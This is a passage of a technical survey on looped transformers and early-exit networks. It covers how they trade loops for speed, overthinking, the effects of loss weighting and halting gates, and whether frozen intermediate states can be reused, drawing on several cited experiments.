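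Retraining was also more reliable than training from scratch. Only 8 of 22 networks learned the 60 shuffles of five objects from scratch with one loop per position. Zhang and colleagues retrained four networks from this budget on the tight one, and all four kept the method and doubled their speed. It seems that the hard part is finding a step-by-step method, and that a network can then speed it up fairly easily.

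The output head shows when each answer becomes readable, but not whether later positions depend on earlier ones. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one position after a given loop and let the network finish. Errors spread only to later positions, and only to those the frontier had not yet reached. The boundary between correct and incorrect answers moved at the speed measured with the output head. The frontier is therefore part of how the network computes its answer. The faster networks still go through the running results in order, so this is compression, as Graves conjectured for parity.

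Zhang and colleagues gave some networks a budget much better suited to a parallel scan. The number of loops grew with the logarithm of the length, with eight loops for 32 shuffles and nine for 64. A scan of 32 shuffles needs five rounds, so eight loops would have been enough. Small networks still learned a steady frontier, which advanced about two positions per loop and was too slow to finish on time. On 32 shuffles of four objects, they got 69% of positions right after eight loops and 97% after 16. Adding learned position markers, which a scan could use to find the result two or four places back, did not change the method.

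### Limits of the budget law

Measured speed departs from required speed at both ends of the range. On the 60 shuffles of five objects, required speeds of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave measured speeds of 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90, but a required speed of 4 gave only about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining shuffles. A table of all pairs of these 60 shuffles has 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries, compared with 576 for four objects. Small networks needed about 4,000 training steps to learn these pairs, compared with about 500 for four objects. With all 120 shuffles of five objects, they had not learned the pairs after 40,000 steps.

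Larger chunks would be even harder. Liu and colleagues point out that a network that processes inputs in chunks without exploiting any structure in the task needs a width that grows exponentially with chunk size. With 60 shuffles, a chunk of four could be any of nearly 13 million sequences.

On parity, the network always processed at least 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops it had. Attention can combine several bits as easily as one, so processing fewer positions per loop would not make the block's function simpler. A network may therefore handle more than one bit at a time even without time pressure.

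A third task followed the law under loose budgets, but under tight ones the frontier disappeared instead of speeding up. Zhang and colleagues do not identify what replaced it. Either a correct method that solves all positions at once or a crude rule that fits the training data would leave no frontier. Compression was the usual response to a tighter budget, but not the only one.

### Faster networks and longer inputs

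Compression keeps the right sequence of results, but the compressed methods worked poorly on longer inputs, even with extra loops. Zhang and colleagues tested the networks that tracked four objects on sequences of 64, twice the longest training length, and gave them two and a half times as many loops as the training rule prescribed. The median network solved 98% of the 64 positions when trained with one loop per position, 19% when trained with one loop per two positions, and none when trained with one per four.

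The networks failed despite having enough loops. At four positions per loop, 64 positions take 16 loops, and these networks had 40. They had learned to take large steps that worked on familiar lengths but failed on longer ones. By the definition used here, that is in effect a shortcut, even though the networks seemed to follow the right procedure within the training range. Compression and shortcuts can therefore overlap, because a network may compute the right intermediate results with a rule that holds only for inputs like those it was trained on.

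These medians are tentative, however, because each comes from only two or four networks. The most generous budget, two loops per position, also gave just 55%, so a looser cap is not always better. The extra loops may also explain some of the low scores. The small networks trained with the logarithmic budget reached 97% on 32 shuffles after 16 loops but fell to 78% after 48. The answers from Zhou and colleagues' models also got worse when the models kept looping. A low score after many extra loops could therefore mean that a network never found the answers or that it failed to keep them.

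Speed does not seem to hurt performance on longer sequences. Zhang and colleagues trained 16 networks on four objects under the same logarithmic budget, from different random starting points, and found that the faster ones did better on longer sequences (rank correlation 0.87). Under a budget this tight, a slow network cannot finish even the training sequences.

They also used an existing benchmark for running parity, in which networks train on 32-bit strings and must then get every position right on longer ones. With one loop per bit, two of four networks solved all 64-bit strings and nearly all 128-bit strings, but no 256-bit strings. With the logarithmic budget, every network solved the 32-bit strings, but none solved any 64-bit string. This second failure is less informative about the rule, because handling 64 bits in nine loops would require processing about seven bits per loop, which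 is probably more than these networks could manage.

### Walking around a ring

The shuffles are listed in the order they are applied, so the left-to-right frontier could be specific to that layout. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used a task whose input has no such order. The input describes a ring of 16 numbered nodes by listing its arrows (3 leads to 11, 11 leads to 6, and so on) in random order. It also gives a starting node and a number of hops from 1 to 15, and the network has to predict the node where those hops end. The loss did not grade the nodes along the way, so the network learned any trace of them in its hidden states without direct supervision.

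Sesodia and colleagues looked for each of these nodes with linear probes. They counted a node as readable if the probe beat a control probe, trained on shuffled labels, by at least 50 percentage points. They compared three looped networks on walks of eight hops:

| Network | Loops | Progress of the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 16 | More than hops | About one hop per loop, finished by loop 12, in two of three training runs |
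| 4 layers × 8 | Same as hops | About one hop per loop on average, but two loops for the first hop and later two hops in one loop |
| 8 layers × 4 | Fewer than hops | Several hops in a single loop |

Sesodia and colleagues see this as agreeing with the results of Zhang and colleagues, and in both studies the number of hops or positions per loop adapted to the number of loops. But all three of Sesodia and colleagues' networks run 32 layers in total, so the network with four loops has four times as many layers per loop as the one with 16. The four-loop network used up to 32 layers for eight hops, while the 16-loop network finished after 24, so the four-loop network did more per loop but no more per layer. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the block stayed the same size, so fewer loops did mean less computation.

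Sesodia and colleagues trained networks with fewer total layers, and most failed to learn the task. With 16 layers, the two best arrangements each solved it in two of five training runs. With eight or fewer, no arrangement solved it. All these runs used the same learning rate, so a different one might have helped, but on this task actually cutting computation led to failure more often than to a faster method.

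A shorter correct method was also available, but at least one network did not use it. On a ring of 16, twelve hops forward lead to the same node as four hops backward. In the network with 16 loops, all twelve nodes of the forward walk were readable, but the three intermediate nodes of the backward route were not. This is consistent with the behavior of the slow networks with 64 loops, which also used the time they had. Sesodia and colleagues did not repeat this check on the network with four loops, where the shorter route would have been more useful.

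They next tested whether the eight-loop network uses these intermediate states. They copied the states from a second prompt, which had the same ring but a different starting node, into the first run at the positions where the network produces the answer. The copied states determined the answer in all three networks shown. In two of them, a copy made after loop 2 or later always led to the second prompt's answer, and in the third this happened from loop 6 on.

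A harder version of the test gave weaker results. If the state holds only the node reached so far, a network given that state in a run with a different ring should continue from that node along the new arrows. Only one of five networks did this more often than chance, and in at most 19% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing. The states may therefore contain more than the current node, such as part of the remaining route, or they may depend on details of the original prompt. One of the networks with 16 loops also answered correctly even though nodes 2 to 7 never became readable. Most of the probe results fit the explanation that the network moves from node to node, but the patching results only partly support it.

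*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* describes networks that loop a two-layer block to follow similar walks on small graphs. Every walk has eight hops, and the loss applies only to the final answer. One network with eight loops advanced about one node per loop on some inputs and about two on others, then stayed at the answer for any remaining loops. With six loops, the speed was irregular. So a network does not always go as slowly as its budget allows, and its speed can vary with the input.

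The same study shows that the loss can matter as much as the number of loops. The researchers trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights. In each pair, one network's loss covered only the answer after loop 8, while the other's also covered the node it should have reached after each earlier loop. They then froze the weights and fitted a linear map that adjusted the hidden state before one extra loop, to test how many hops the block could be made to take in that loop. The networks trained on every loop made one hop in 100% of cases and two hops in 13%, compared with 67% and 51% for those trained only on the final answer. Training on every loop had tied the block to one hop at a time, leaving less room for faster steps than training only on the final answer did.

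All of these networks are small, with at most about 26 million weights, and each learned a single artificial task in which every intermediate result has a known value. Larger models may not show the same pattern. Sesodia and colleagues note that other researchers found little evidence that Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights, performs one step per loop. They suggest that the method of reading the hidden states may explain some of this. Training may explain the rest, because Huginn's number of loops changed at random from one training step to the next, so it had no fixed budget to adapt to.

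### How much depends on shared weights?

The ordinary language models that Li and colleagues studied learned scans, while looped transformers learned a step-by-step method with a steady frontier on much the same tasks. One likely reason is that a looped transformer uses the same weights in every round, which suits a method that repeats one operation. Each round of a scan is slightly different, because it has to reach back one place, then two, then four.

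Zhang and colleagues tested weight sharing in networks that all ran 12 layers but had between one and 12 separate sets of weights. When they made the layers narrower to keep the total number of weights the same, sharing helped. On sequences of 64 shuffles of four objects, accuracy was 21% with one set and 15% with 12. On the 60 shuffles of five objects, networks with three or more sets did not learn the task. But when they kept the width the same and let the number of weights grow about tenfold, networks with 12 sets did slightly better than those with one, at 26% against 21% on four objects and 15% against 10% on five. Sharing thus helps a network use a limited number of weights better, but a network can learn these tasks without it.

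The results on the ring are similar. At the learning rate that Sesodia and colleagues used for most of their runs, a block of four layers looped eight times solved the task in all five training runs. An ordinary network with 32 separate layers never did, despite having eight times as many weights. But at about a third of that rate, the ordinary network succeeded in four of five runs. It could therefore represent a solution, and much of its disadvantage came from difficulty in training.

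That solution looked quite different from the looped one. On four-hop walks, the looped network's intermediate nodes became readable a few layers apart, starting around layer 8. In the ordinary network, almost nothing beyond the starting node was readable for the first 25 layers, and then the three intermediate nodes and the answer all appeared within a few layers. Sesodia and colleagues probed only the position just before the answer, so the network may have been working at other positions during those first 25 layers. It could have used the positions that hold the arrows to compute where two hops lead from each node, much as in a scan, and collected the result at the end.

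Both networks ran 32 layers on the same task, so the number of layers cannot explain why one solution was gradual and the other appeared late. Shared weights are the main difference, although the looped network also had a marker for each loop and a different initialization.

A network can also learn a gradual solution without shared weights. Sesodia and colleagues returned to the higher learning rate and trained the ordinary network with an added loss on predictions read from intermediate layers, alongside the loss on the final layer's predictions. The network now solved the task in two of five runs, and in both, the nodes became readable one after another between layers 10 and 28, though at uneven intervals. The added loss trained layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the same text as the final layer, and never used the intermediate nodes as targets.

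## What do early exits do to a network's intermediate layers?

The loss that Sesodia and colleagues added at layers 8, 16 and 24 only aided training, and the network still took its answers from the last layer. Early-exit networks use the same kind of loss, but they can also stop at an intermediate layer and give the answer computed there. Training rewards the network for producing good answers early, but does not penalize it for running the remaining layers.

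### Several heads and a threshold

Engineers attach answer heads at several depths. During training, every input runs through all the layers, every head gives an answer, and the loss is a weighted sum:

loss = w₁ × (loss at head 1) + w₂ × (loss at head 2) + … + w_K × (loss at the last head)

A larger w₁ makes the first head's answer matter more. After training, the network stops at the first head whose confidence reaches a threshold. In an image classifier, each head gives every possible label a probability, and its confidence is usually the highest of these. Suppose a network has heads after 25%, 50% and 100% of its computation, and four images produce these confidences:

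| Image | Confidence at 25% | Confidence at 50% | Cost with threshold 0.8 | Cost with threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | not needed | 25% | 25% |
| B | 0.85 | 0.96 | 25% | 50% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.88 | 50% | 100% |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | | 50% | 69% |

Engineers can change the threshold without retraining the network. But a head can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If the first head is wrong about image B, the lower threshold saves a quarter of the computation on that image but produces an error.

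### One layer, two jobs

The loss at each head trains only that head and the layers below it, so the lowest layers receive gradients from every head, and these may conflict. The first head needs features that already separate cats from cars, while later layers may need fine details that the first head can't use. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe this as a dilemma, because the features a layer should extract depend on how many layers are left before the answer.

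They measured the conflict on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They added one intermediate head to a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, at one of six depths, and gave its loss the same weight as the final head's. The extra head reduced the final head's accuracy by up to 7%, and the drop was larger when the extra head was closer to the input. A DenseNet's accuracy fell much less. A ResNet adds the output of each group of layers to a running sum, whereas a DenseNet passes earlier outputs on separately, so its later layers can bypass features that the early head has distorted.

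Huang and colleagues suggest that an early head makes the layers below it discard information that later layers need. The DenseNet result fits this explanation, but they did not measure the information itself.

Early heads do not always harm the final answer. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) added six heads to each of four image classifiers and trained heads and layers together from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the last of the six heads on the VGG-16 network reached 63.1% accuracy, while the same network without extra heads reached 58.6%. Even their ResNet gained slightly. This may be because they gave early heads little weight. Each weight started at 0.01 and rose to the head's share of the full computation, which was about 0.15 for the first head and 0.9 for the sixth. The two studies also used different networks, so the weights may not be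 the whole explanation.

### Right answers that later layers spoil

Kaya and colleagues say that a network overthinks when it reaches the right answer at an early head and then keeps computing. To find out how often this happens, they froze a trained VGG-16 and fitted six heads to it. Because the network was frozen, the heads could not change its answers. Much like the probes described earlier, they showed what was already readable at each depth.

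If every Tiny ImageNet photograph could stop at the first head that gives the right label, 24% would stop at the first head and 15%, 14%, 6%, 8% and 4% at the next five. The remaining 29% would run to the end. The heads come after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the computation, so the average cost would be

0.24 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.14 × 0.45 + 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 1 ≈ 0.57

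of the full cost. No real stopping rule can achieve this, because it would have to know which answers are right.

Later layers also turned right answers into wrong ones. VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the photographs. In 16% of all photographs, the final head was wrong after at least one early head had been right. Such cases made up as much as half of all errors across the networks and datasets. In one photograph, the first head relied on the overall shape of a banana, while the final head relied on its peeled top and predicted "ice cream".

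Stopping early would not recover most of these answers, though, because with any reasonable confidence threshold, most of these photographs would still have continued to the later layers. The right answers that later layers overturned had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers. Some may also have been right by chance, since six early heads have six chances to hit the right label.

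With a real confidence threshold and at most half of its full computation on average, VGG-16 classified 44.2% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly when the exit heads were fitted to the frozen network, and 56.2% when the heads and layers were trained together. The early layers of an ordinary network therefore seem to hold less usable information about the answer than they could.

### Training the heads together or separately

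Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, compared three ways of training early exits. In separate training, engineers train the network, freeze it and then fit the heads. In joint training, they train everything together from the start. In mixed training, they first train the network alone and then continue with the heads attached and nothing frozen. (There are other variants. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes a method that updates the network in one iteration and the heads in the next.)

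For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy depended on the average computation allowed:

| Training | 25% of full cost | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10.2% | 35.2% | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Joint | 36.4% | 61.9% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Mixed | 35.9% | 63.0% | 70.8% | 71.2% |

Joint training more than triples accuracy at the smallest budget but lowers it by three percentage points at the largest. Mixed training avoids most of that loss, which suggests that much of the conflict comes from training early heads while the network is still learning its basic features.

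Accuracy at full budget did not drop in every case. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet reached 73.8% with separate training, 74.2% with joint training and 75.9% with mixed training. Extra heads may help more when there is less training data, but Kubaty and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Larger heads can do more of the work themselves, but on a frozen network they improved accuracy less than joint training did. With a quarter of the computation, one-layer heads on a frozen vision transformer reached 26.4% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and heads with two wide layers reached 34.0%. Joint training with one-layer heads reached 42.5%. Joint training therefore changes what the layers compute, as well as how well the heads use it.

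Kubaty and colleagues also looked for signs of this change inside the networks, and two of their measurements seem to conflict with the idea that early heads make early layers discard information. The rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, rose when heads could influence the layers. Early layers also retained more information about the input than those of an ordinary network, while the last layers retained less. However, both measure information in general, so the early layers may still have lost particular details that later layers needed. The information estimates are also rough, since they sometimes increase from one layer to the next, which the true amount of information about the input cannot do.

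Kubaty and colleagues also compared the weights that the three methods produced for a small ResNet. They matched up corresponding units in two trained networks, then gradually blended one network's weights into the other's. The loss stayed low all the way between the separate and mixed networks, but rose between either of these and the jointly trained one. Having early heads from the start had led training to a different kind of solution. This does not show whether the joint network used a different algorithm, since two networks can compute similar things with quite different weights.

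### Language models that can stop halfway

Ordinary language models make poor early-exit networks. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) applied the output head of the 32-layer Llama 1 7B after every layer while the model completed a short Python function. On average, a token needed about 23 layers, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. For one token, the prediction was already "range" at layer 7, changed to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

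LayerSkip trains a model to make predictions from its intermediate layers as well as its last, using the same output head at every depth. The training loss gives much more weight to predictions from later layers. LayerSkip also skips layers at random during training, a technique called layer dropout. The probability of a skip rises from zero at the first layer to, for example, 10% at the last, so the model learns to depend less on its last layers. Computing the loss for every layer at every step reduced the last layer's accuracy and slowed training, so LayerSkip usually computes it for only some of the layers at each step.

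They continued the training of several Llama models in this way and measured the last and middle layers before and after:

| Model and test | Last layer, before | Last layer, after | Middle layer, before | Middle layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, NaturalQuestions | 25.1% | 23.2% | 0.06% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 65.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 14.8% |
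| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.5% | 60.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. By this measure, training for early exit took the middle layer of Llama 2 (layer 16 of 32) from useless to fairly good on ordinary text, but the layer still answered few factual questions correctly. The training seems to have moved the easier part of the prediction to layer 16, while much of the factual knowledge remained available only in later layers. Open-ended questions are also harder for a weak layer than the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, because errors build up when a model writes several tokens.

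Early exits may not have caused the drop at Llama 3's last layer. The original model used for comparison did not receive the extra training data, and that data alone could have lowered some scores. Elhoushi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning a 24-layer model to turn requests into structured commands, with and without LayerSkip. With LayerSkip, exact matches at layer 12 rose from 0 to 77%, while those at the last layer fell by 3%.

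LayerSkip can also avoid most early-exit errors by treating early answers as drafts. The first layers generate several tokens, and the remaining layers then check them all at once and correct any that the full model would not have generated. The later layers reuse the early layers' stored results, so the model does not repeat that work. This made generation up to 2.16 times as fast, depending on the task.

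In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) trained language models with layer dropout but without the extra loss at intermediate layers, in more than 2,400 runs. Predictions from these models stayed about as good when they stopped at any of a range of later layers, while stopping even one layer early made predictions much worse in models trained without dropout.

Dropping layers during training did little harm to the last layer's performance when the dropout was strongest in the later layers and faded out as training went on. In a model with 906 million weights, dropout that saved 10% of training computation raised the final loss by only 0.1%, though saving 20% raised it by about 1.6%. The benefit also depended on which layers were skipped in training. Models that had skipped only every other layer performed well when intermediate layers were removed, but not with early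 exits.

The 2026 study also tested whether dropout improved the layers themselves or only the exit heads. It froze the trained models and added small exit modules, each with its own transformer layer, trained to match the model's final predictions. This method, called Balcony, improves early exits without changing the model. Even with Balcony, models trained with dropout had better early exits than models trained without it, so dropout had changed the layers in a way that the extra modules could not fully reproduce.

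### When the gate also sets the loss weights

In all these networks, engineers set the weight of each head's loss. With a halting gate like PonderNet's, the gate's stopping probabilities serve as the weights instead, so the gate determines both when the network exits and how much training the hidden state at each loop receives.

If a gate gives loop 1 a probability of 0.6 and loop 6 a probability of 0.02, the loss at loop 1 counts 30 times as much as the loss at loop 6. The state at loop 6 may never become much better than the state at loop 1, in which case running the extra loops would help little.

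The fixed loss weights that Popescu and colleagues used on arithmetic problems separate these two roles. The best weights for loops 1 to 6 were 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17, where loop 6 received the weight left over from the first five.

The problems used arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and the models looped a block of four layers up to six times. With the fixed weights and a confidence rule, they reached 99% accuracy with about 1.5 loops on average over three training runs. Stopping every problem at the same loop took 3.5 loops for the same accuracy. With equal weights for all loops, the models reached 98% at 2.7 loops and never reached 99%.

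The researchers also describe one run of each kind of training in detail. The model with fixed weights had 100% accuracy after all six loops, and kept it when a confidence rule stopped it after 1.26 loops on average. The model trained jointly with a gate had 75% accuracy when the gate stopped it, after 1.59 loops on average, and only 76% when it ran all six loops. Its later states lacked the better answers too, so stopping too early was not the only problem.

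That run used one combination of settings, and the harm from joint training depends on both the settings and the task. With the same prior but a better choice of β, the weight that pulls the gate towards the prior, gates reached 95%, though none reached 98%. On parity with up to 40 bits, gates were about 99% accurate and used 1.4 to 2.4 loops, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for fixed weights and a confidence rule.

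To find out whether the problem lay in the gate or the hidden states, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. A new gate could change which exit was used, but not the answer at any exit. On the models trained with fixed weights, the new gates almost matched the last loop's accuracy with far fewer loops, so a gate of this kind can learn a good stopping rule. On the models trained jointly with a gate, new gates did no better than the original ones, even when the new gates were more complex. The problem therefore lay mainly in the hidden states that joint training had produced.

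Fixed weights caused the same neglect of later loops as the gate when they favoured the first loop too strongly. If 70% of the weight goes to loop 1 and each later loop gets 30% as much as the one before, loop 6 gets about 0.2%. Accuracy then levelled off at a lower value, and extra loops no longer helped.

A similar problem can arise when the gate is trained on a frozen model. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) trained a small classifier to predict whether an intermediate layer's answer would match the last layer's. The classifier did better when all layers had equal weight than when it learned only from the layers up to the first correct exit.

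Fixed early weights clearly shifted the computation to earlier loops. Most of the arithmetic problems needed only one pass through four layers, and the full six loops still gave perfect accuracy in the detailed run. The model could have compressed the computation or found another correct method. Popescu and colleagues measured the final answer at each loop but not the intermediate results of the arithmetic, so their experiments can't show which happened.

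### Ouro's exit gate

The gate in Ouro, a family of looped language models, can also shape the hidden states during the first stage of training, when its probabilities weight the losses. The second stage freezes everything except the gate. The two Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and run up to four loops.

When Popescu and colleagues compared this gate with simple stopping rules, the results were mixed, as these examples show:

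| Model and benchmark | Gate | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, HellaSwag | 72.8% at 3.94 loops | 72.9% at 3.13 loops |
| Ouro-2.6B, MMLU | 74.4% at 3.33 loops | 74.7% at 3.30 loops |
| Ouro-2.6B, HellaSwag | 77.5% at 2.93 loops | 77.6% at 3.69 loops |
| Ouro-2.6B, OpenBookQA | 43.4% at 3.78 loops | 41.6% at 2.63 loops |

The simple rule was more accurate while using less compute in only three of the 12 comparisons, and no rule was best in all of them. These results do not show that the gate damaged the hidden states, as joint training did on the arithmetic task. Testing that would require retraining Ouro with fixed loss weights.

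Running fewer loops does at least save time. On four benchmarks, the gate made Ouro-1.4B between 1.24 and 1.58 times as fast as running all four loops. Cutting the small arithmetic models from six loops to 1.26 made them only 1.36 times as fast, because the loops were only part of the running time.

### Do early exits favour misleading features?

The first layers of an image classifier tend to detect simple features such as edges, colours and textures. Misleading cues are often simple too. In Waterbirds, a dataset for studying this problem, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A head after a few layers may recognise water but not a bird's shape. Training would reward it for using the background, and its confidence would be high. Given a water bird in a forest, the network might then stop with the wrong answer before reaching the layers that could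 have recognised the bird.

That would be a shortcut, but there is little direct evidence on whether early exits make it more likely. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They trained pairs of classifiers side by side, one on clean images and one on images with a misleading cue, such as a digit in the corner that almost always matched the right label. The two networks shared some blocks of layers, which learned from only one kind of data. By varying which blocks were shared, they measured how much each part of the network contributed to errors on clean images.

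No single block was responsible. Early blocks mostly contributed by encoding the misleading cue, and late blocks mostly by losing the features that would have given the right answer. An early exit head could therefore use the cue, but it may also have access to more of the useful features than a late one. The distribution of these effects across blocks varied a lot between datasets and architectures, and none of the networks had early exits.

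Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) ran a more direct test in *OccamNets* and got a more favourable result. They built image classifiers that exit as early as possible and trained them on images with known misleading cues. In one dataset of handwritten digits, each digit had its own colour, size and background 95% of the time. On test images that broke these patterns, the networks were much more accurate than ordinary ones and matched or beat other methods for reducing errors from misleading cues.

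Early exits alone may not explain OccamNets' good results, because OccamNets also limit how much of the image each answer depends on, and their loss makes later heads concentrate on examples that earlier heads find hard. The first head is trained to favour easy examples, but its gradient does not reach the shared layers, and the network never uses its answers after training. In effect, the first head is expected to pick up misleading cues, and these restrictions keep it from doing damage. A cleaner test would change only the exits and compare how well jointly and separately trained heads classify rare cases such as water birds on land.

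A misleading cue can also take effect only in the later layers. Kaya and colleagues studied a VGG-16 that an attacker had trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. They froze the network and added early-exit heads. On images with the square, the fourth head was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38%, and the final head 12%. Early exits with a confidence threshold of 0.8 raised accuracy on these images to 84%. A white square is a very simple visual cue, so simple cues do not always dominate the early layers. But the heads were added after the attack, and heads trained together with the network on the attacker's images might have learned to use the square.

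Shifted data present a different risk, because the stopping rule may not detect that inputs have become harder. Tran and colleagues trained recurrent classifiers on photographs with slight noise. The classifiers needed six steps to reach 60% accuracy at a medium level of noise and 13 at a high level. A confidence threshold helps with such images only if confidence falls along with accuracy; if confidence stays high, the network stops when more computation would be most useful. The results of Popescu and colleagues are more encouraging. On arithmetic problems with more operations than any in training, their models with fixed loss weights stayed uncertain for more loops, so a confidence rule would at least have kept them computing.

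## Can later computation reuse an answer that is already readable inside the network?

When a whole network exits early, its hidden state only has to yield the right answer. Stopping computation at a single position is riskier because the other positions keep running and use the stopped position's state. An output head may read the right answer from that state even though the state is a poor input for later computation.

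Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish three properties that an accuracy score does not separate. A network has computed an answer if its output head gives that answer after some loop, and it has retained the answer if the head still gives it many loops later. A hidden state is reusable if researchers can hold it fixed from some loop onwards and the network still gives correct outputs at later positions.

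### A task with a known continuation

The looped transformers in these experiments run Mealy machines. A Mealy machine is always in one of a few states. Each input symbol moves it to a new state (or leaves it where it is) and makes it output a symbol. Here is a small one:

| Current state | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | go to B, output 1 | stay in A, output 0 |
| B | go to C, output 0 | go to A, output 1 |
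| C | stay in C, output 1 | go to B, output 0 |

From state A, the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0 lead through B, C, B and C, and the outputs are 1, 0, 0, 0. The network receives the starting state, the table and the input symbols, and must give the new state and the output for each symbol. The machines in the experiments had four, six or eight states, and the symbol names changed from example to example, so the network had to use the table it was given.

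The task is useful for interventions because the past affects later states and outputs only through the current state. Suppose researchers replace state C with state B after the second symbol. The remaining inputs, 1 and 0, should now lead to states A and B instead of B and C, with outputs 1, 1 instead of 0, 0. A simulator can compute the correct continuation after any such change, so the researchers can check whether the network follows it exactly, not just whether its output changes.

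The networks looped a two-layer block once per symbol, for up to 32 symbols. The answer at position 1 became correct at loop 1, the answer at position 2 at loop 2, and so on. The shuffling networks with one loop per position showed the same pattern.

### Answers that fade

The networks graded only on the last position quickly lost many of their answers there. After one extra loop, 61% were still right, and by loop 64 only 22% were. The networks had lost answers at earlier positions even sooner. At loop 32, no example had all 32 answers right, although the network had computed each one correctly at its own loop.

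The training explains this fairly well. It included shorter sequences, always with as many loops as symbols. A network graded on the last position therefore had to give the answer at position 5 after loop 5, when the sequence was five symbols long, but never after loop 6 or loop 30. If the loss grades a randomly chosen position instead, the answer at position 5 can count after loop 32, so the network has to keep it. These are averages over three networks of each kind:

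| Positions graded in training | Last answer right, loop 32 | Last answer right, loop 64 | All 32 right, loop 32 | All 32 right, loop 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 100% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 100% | 74% |
| One at random | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 96% |

Grading one random position is probably no better than grading all of them. Two of the three networks in the middle row kept every answer, and the third lowered the average.

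Varying the number of loops during training also helps a network keep its answer. Zhou and colleagues trained some networks with exactly four more loops than symbols and others with between zero and eight more (four on average). In both groups, the loss covered only the last position. At loop 64, the first group got 30% of the last answers right and the second got 86%. The second group was somewhat less accurate at loop 36 (87% against 94%), partly because some of its networks never fully learned the task. Keeping an answer for longer did not reliably help with longer inputs.

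Researchers call this loss of correct answers overthinking, the term Kaya and colleagues used for image classifiers. It also occurs in looped models on less artificial tasks. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a Sudoku solver that got 62.2% of puzzles right after 468 layers of computation and 58.1% after 1,872. In the second half of a long run, the solver still changed its predictions for empty cells 77 times per puzzle, and the number of wrong cells rose slightly. A model with a different architecture kept improving over the same depth and reached 90.9%.

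*SanSi* (2026) is a looped decision-making model trained with eight loops. Running it for 16 loops changed 10.8% of its answers, with 5.1% going from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right. In language models, *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports that extra loops raised the loss by 0.454 in an ordinary looped model with 191 million weights, but by only 0.060 in a model that combines its loops' results differently. So how well a model retains an answer through extra loops depends on its architecture as well as on the loss it was trained with.

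The training budget also matters. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained under a tight budget got 74% of positions correct on addition modulo 60 after 16 loops, but 5% after 48.

### One state redirects the whole run

The network may still use what it has computed even if the answer fades. Zhou and colleagues paired inputs that had the same machine and the same symbols after position 8 but different states at position 8. After loop 8, they copied the hidden state at that position from one run into the other and let the network finish. In 237 of 256 pairs, the two continuations differed somewhere, so a network that ignored the swap would fail on those pairs.

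In each of ten networks, all 237 runs followed the new continuation. Every state and output was correct at all 24 remaining positions, with each position read at its own loop. Training graded only the last position and included no runtime penalty, yet the networks reused their intermediate results instead of deriving them again from the first symbol.

### Readable a few loops too early

A halting rule may stop updating a position once its answer appears. The Universal Transformer, a looped transformer with a gate for each position, copies the state of a stopped position unchanged into every later step. Zhou and colleagues tested the earliest possible stopping point by saving the state at position k after loop k and restoring it after every later loop, while the other positions continued as usual.

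They did this with networks that retain answers well. For one group, the loss had graded a random position. For the other, it had graded the last position, partly after a random number of loops. The accuracy of the last answer depended heavily on when each state stopped changing:

| State frozen | Random position graded | Random number of loops |
|---|---|---|
| When its answer appears | 4.1% | 6.3% |
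| One loop later | 80% | 20% |
| Two loops later | 99.8% | 87% |
| Four loops later | 100% | 99.8% |

As a control, the researchers stored each answer outside the network when it appeared and left the hidden states unchanged. Nearly all the stored answers were right, so the answers were present when the states were frozen, but the later positions lacked a usable state.

The errors begin when position 1 stops after loop 1 and misses its loop 2 update. At loop 3, position 3 reads the states that positions 1 to 3 had after loop 2, and that missing update is the only difference from a normal run. In networks graded on the last position, this alone lowered accuracy at position 3 to 68%, and the errors then built up along the sequence. Freezing only the first eight positions was nearly as harmful, and so was freezing the states of networks with about 32 times as many weights in the block.

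It is unclear what the missing updates contribute. These networks have no markers for position or loop number, so the changing state may also help later positions find their predecessor or keep track of time. Freezing it would disrupt either function even if the stored machine state were intact.

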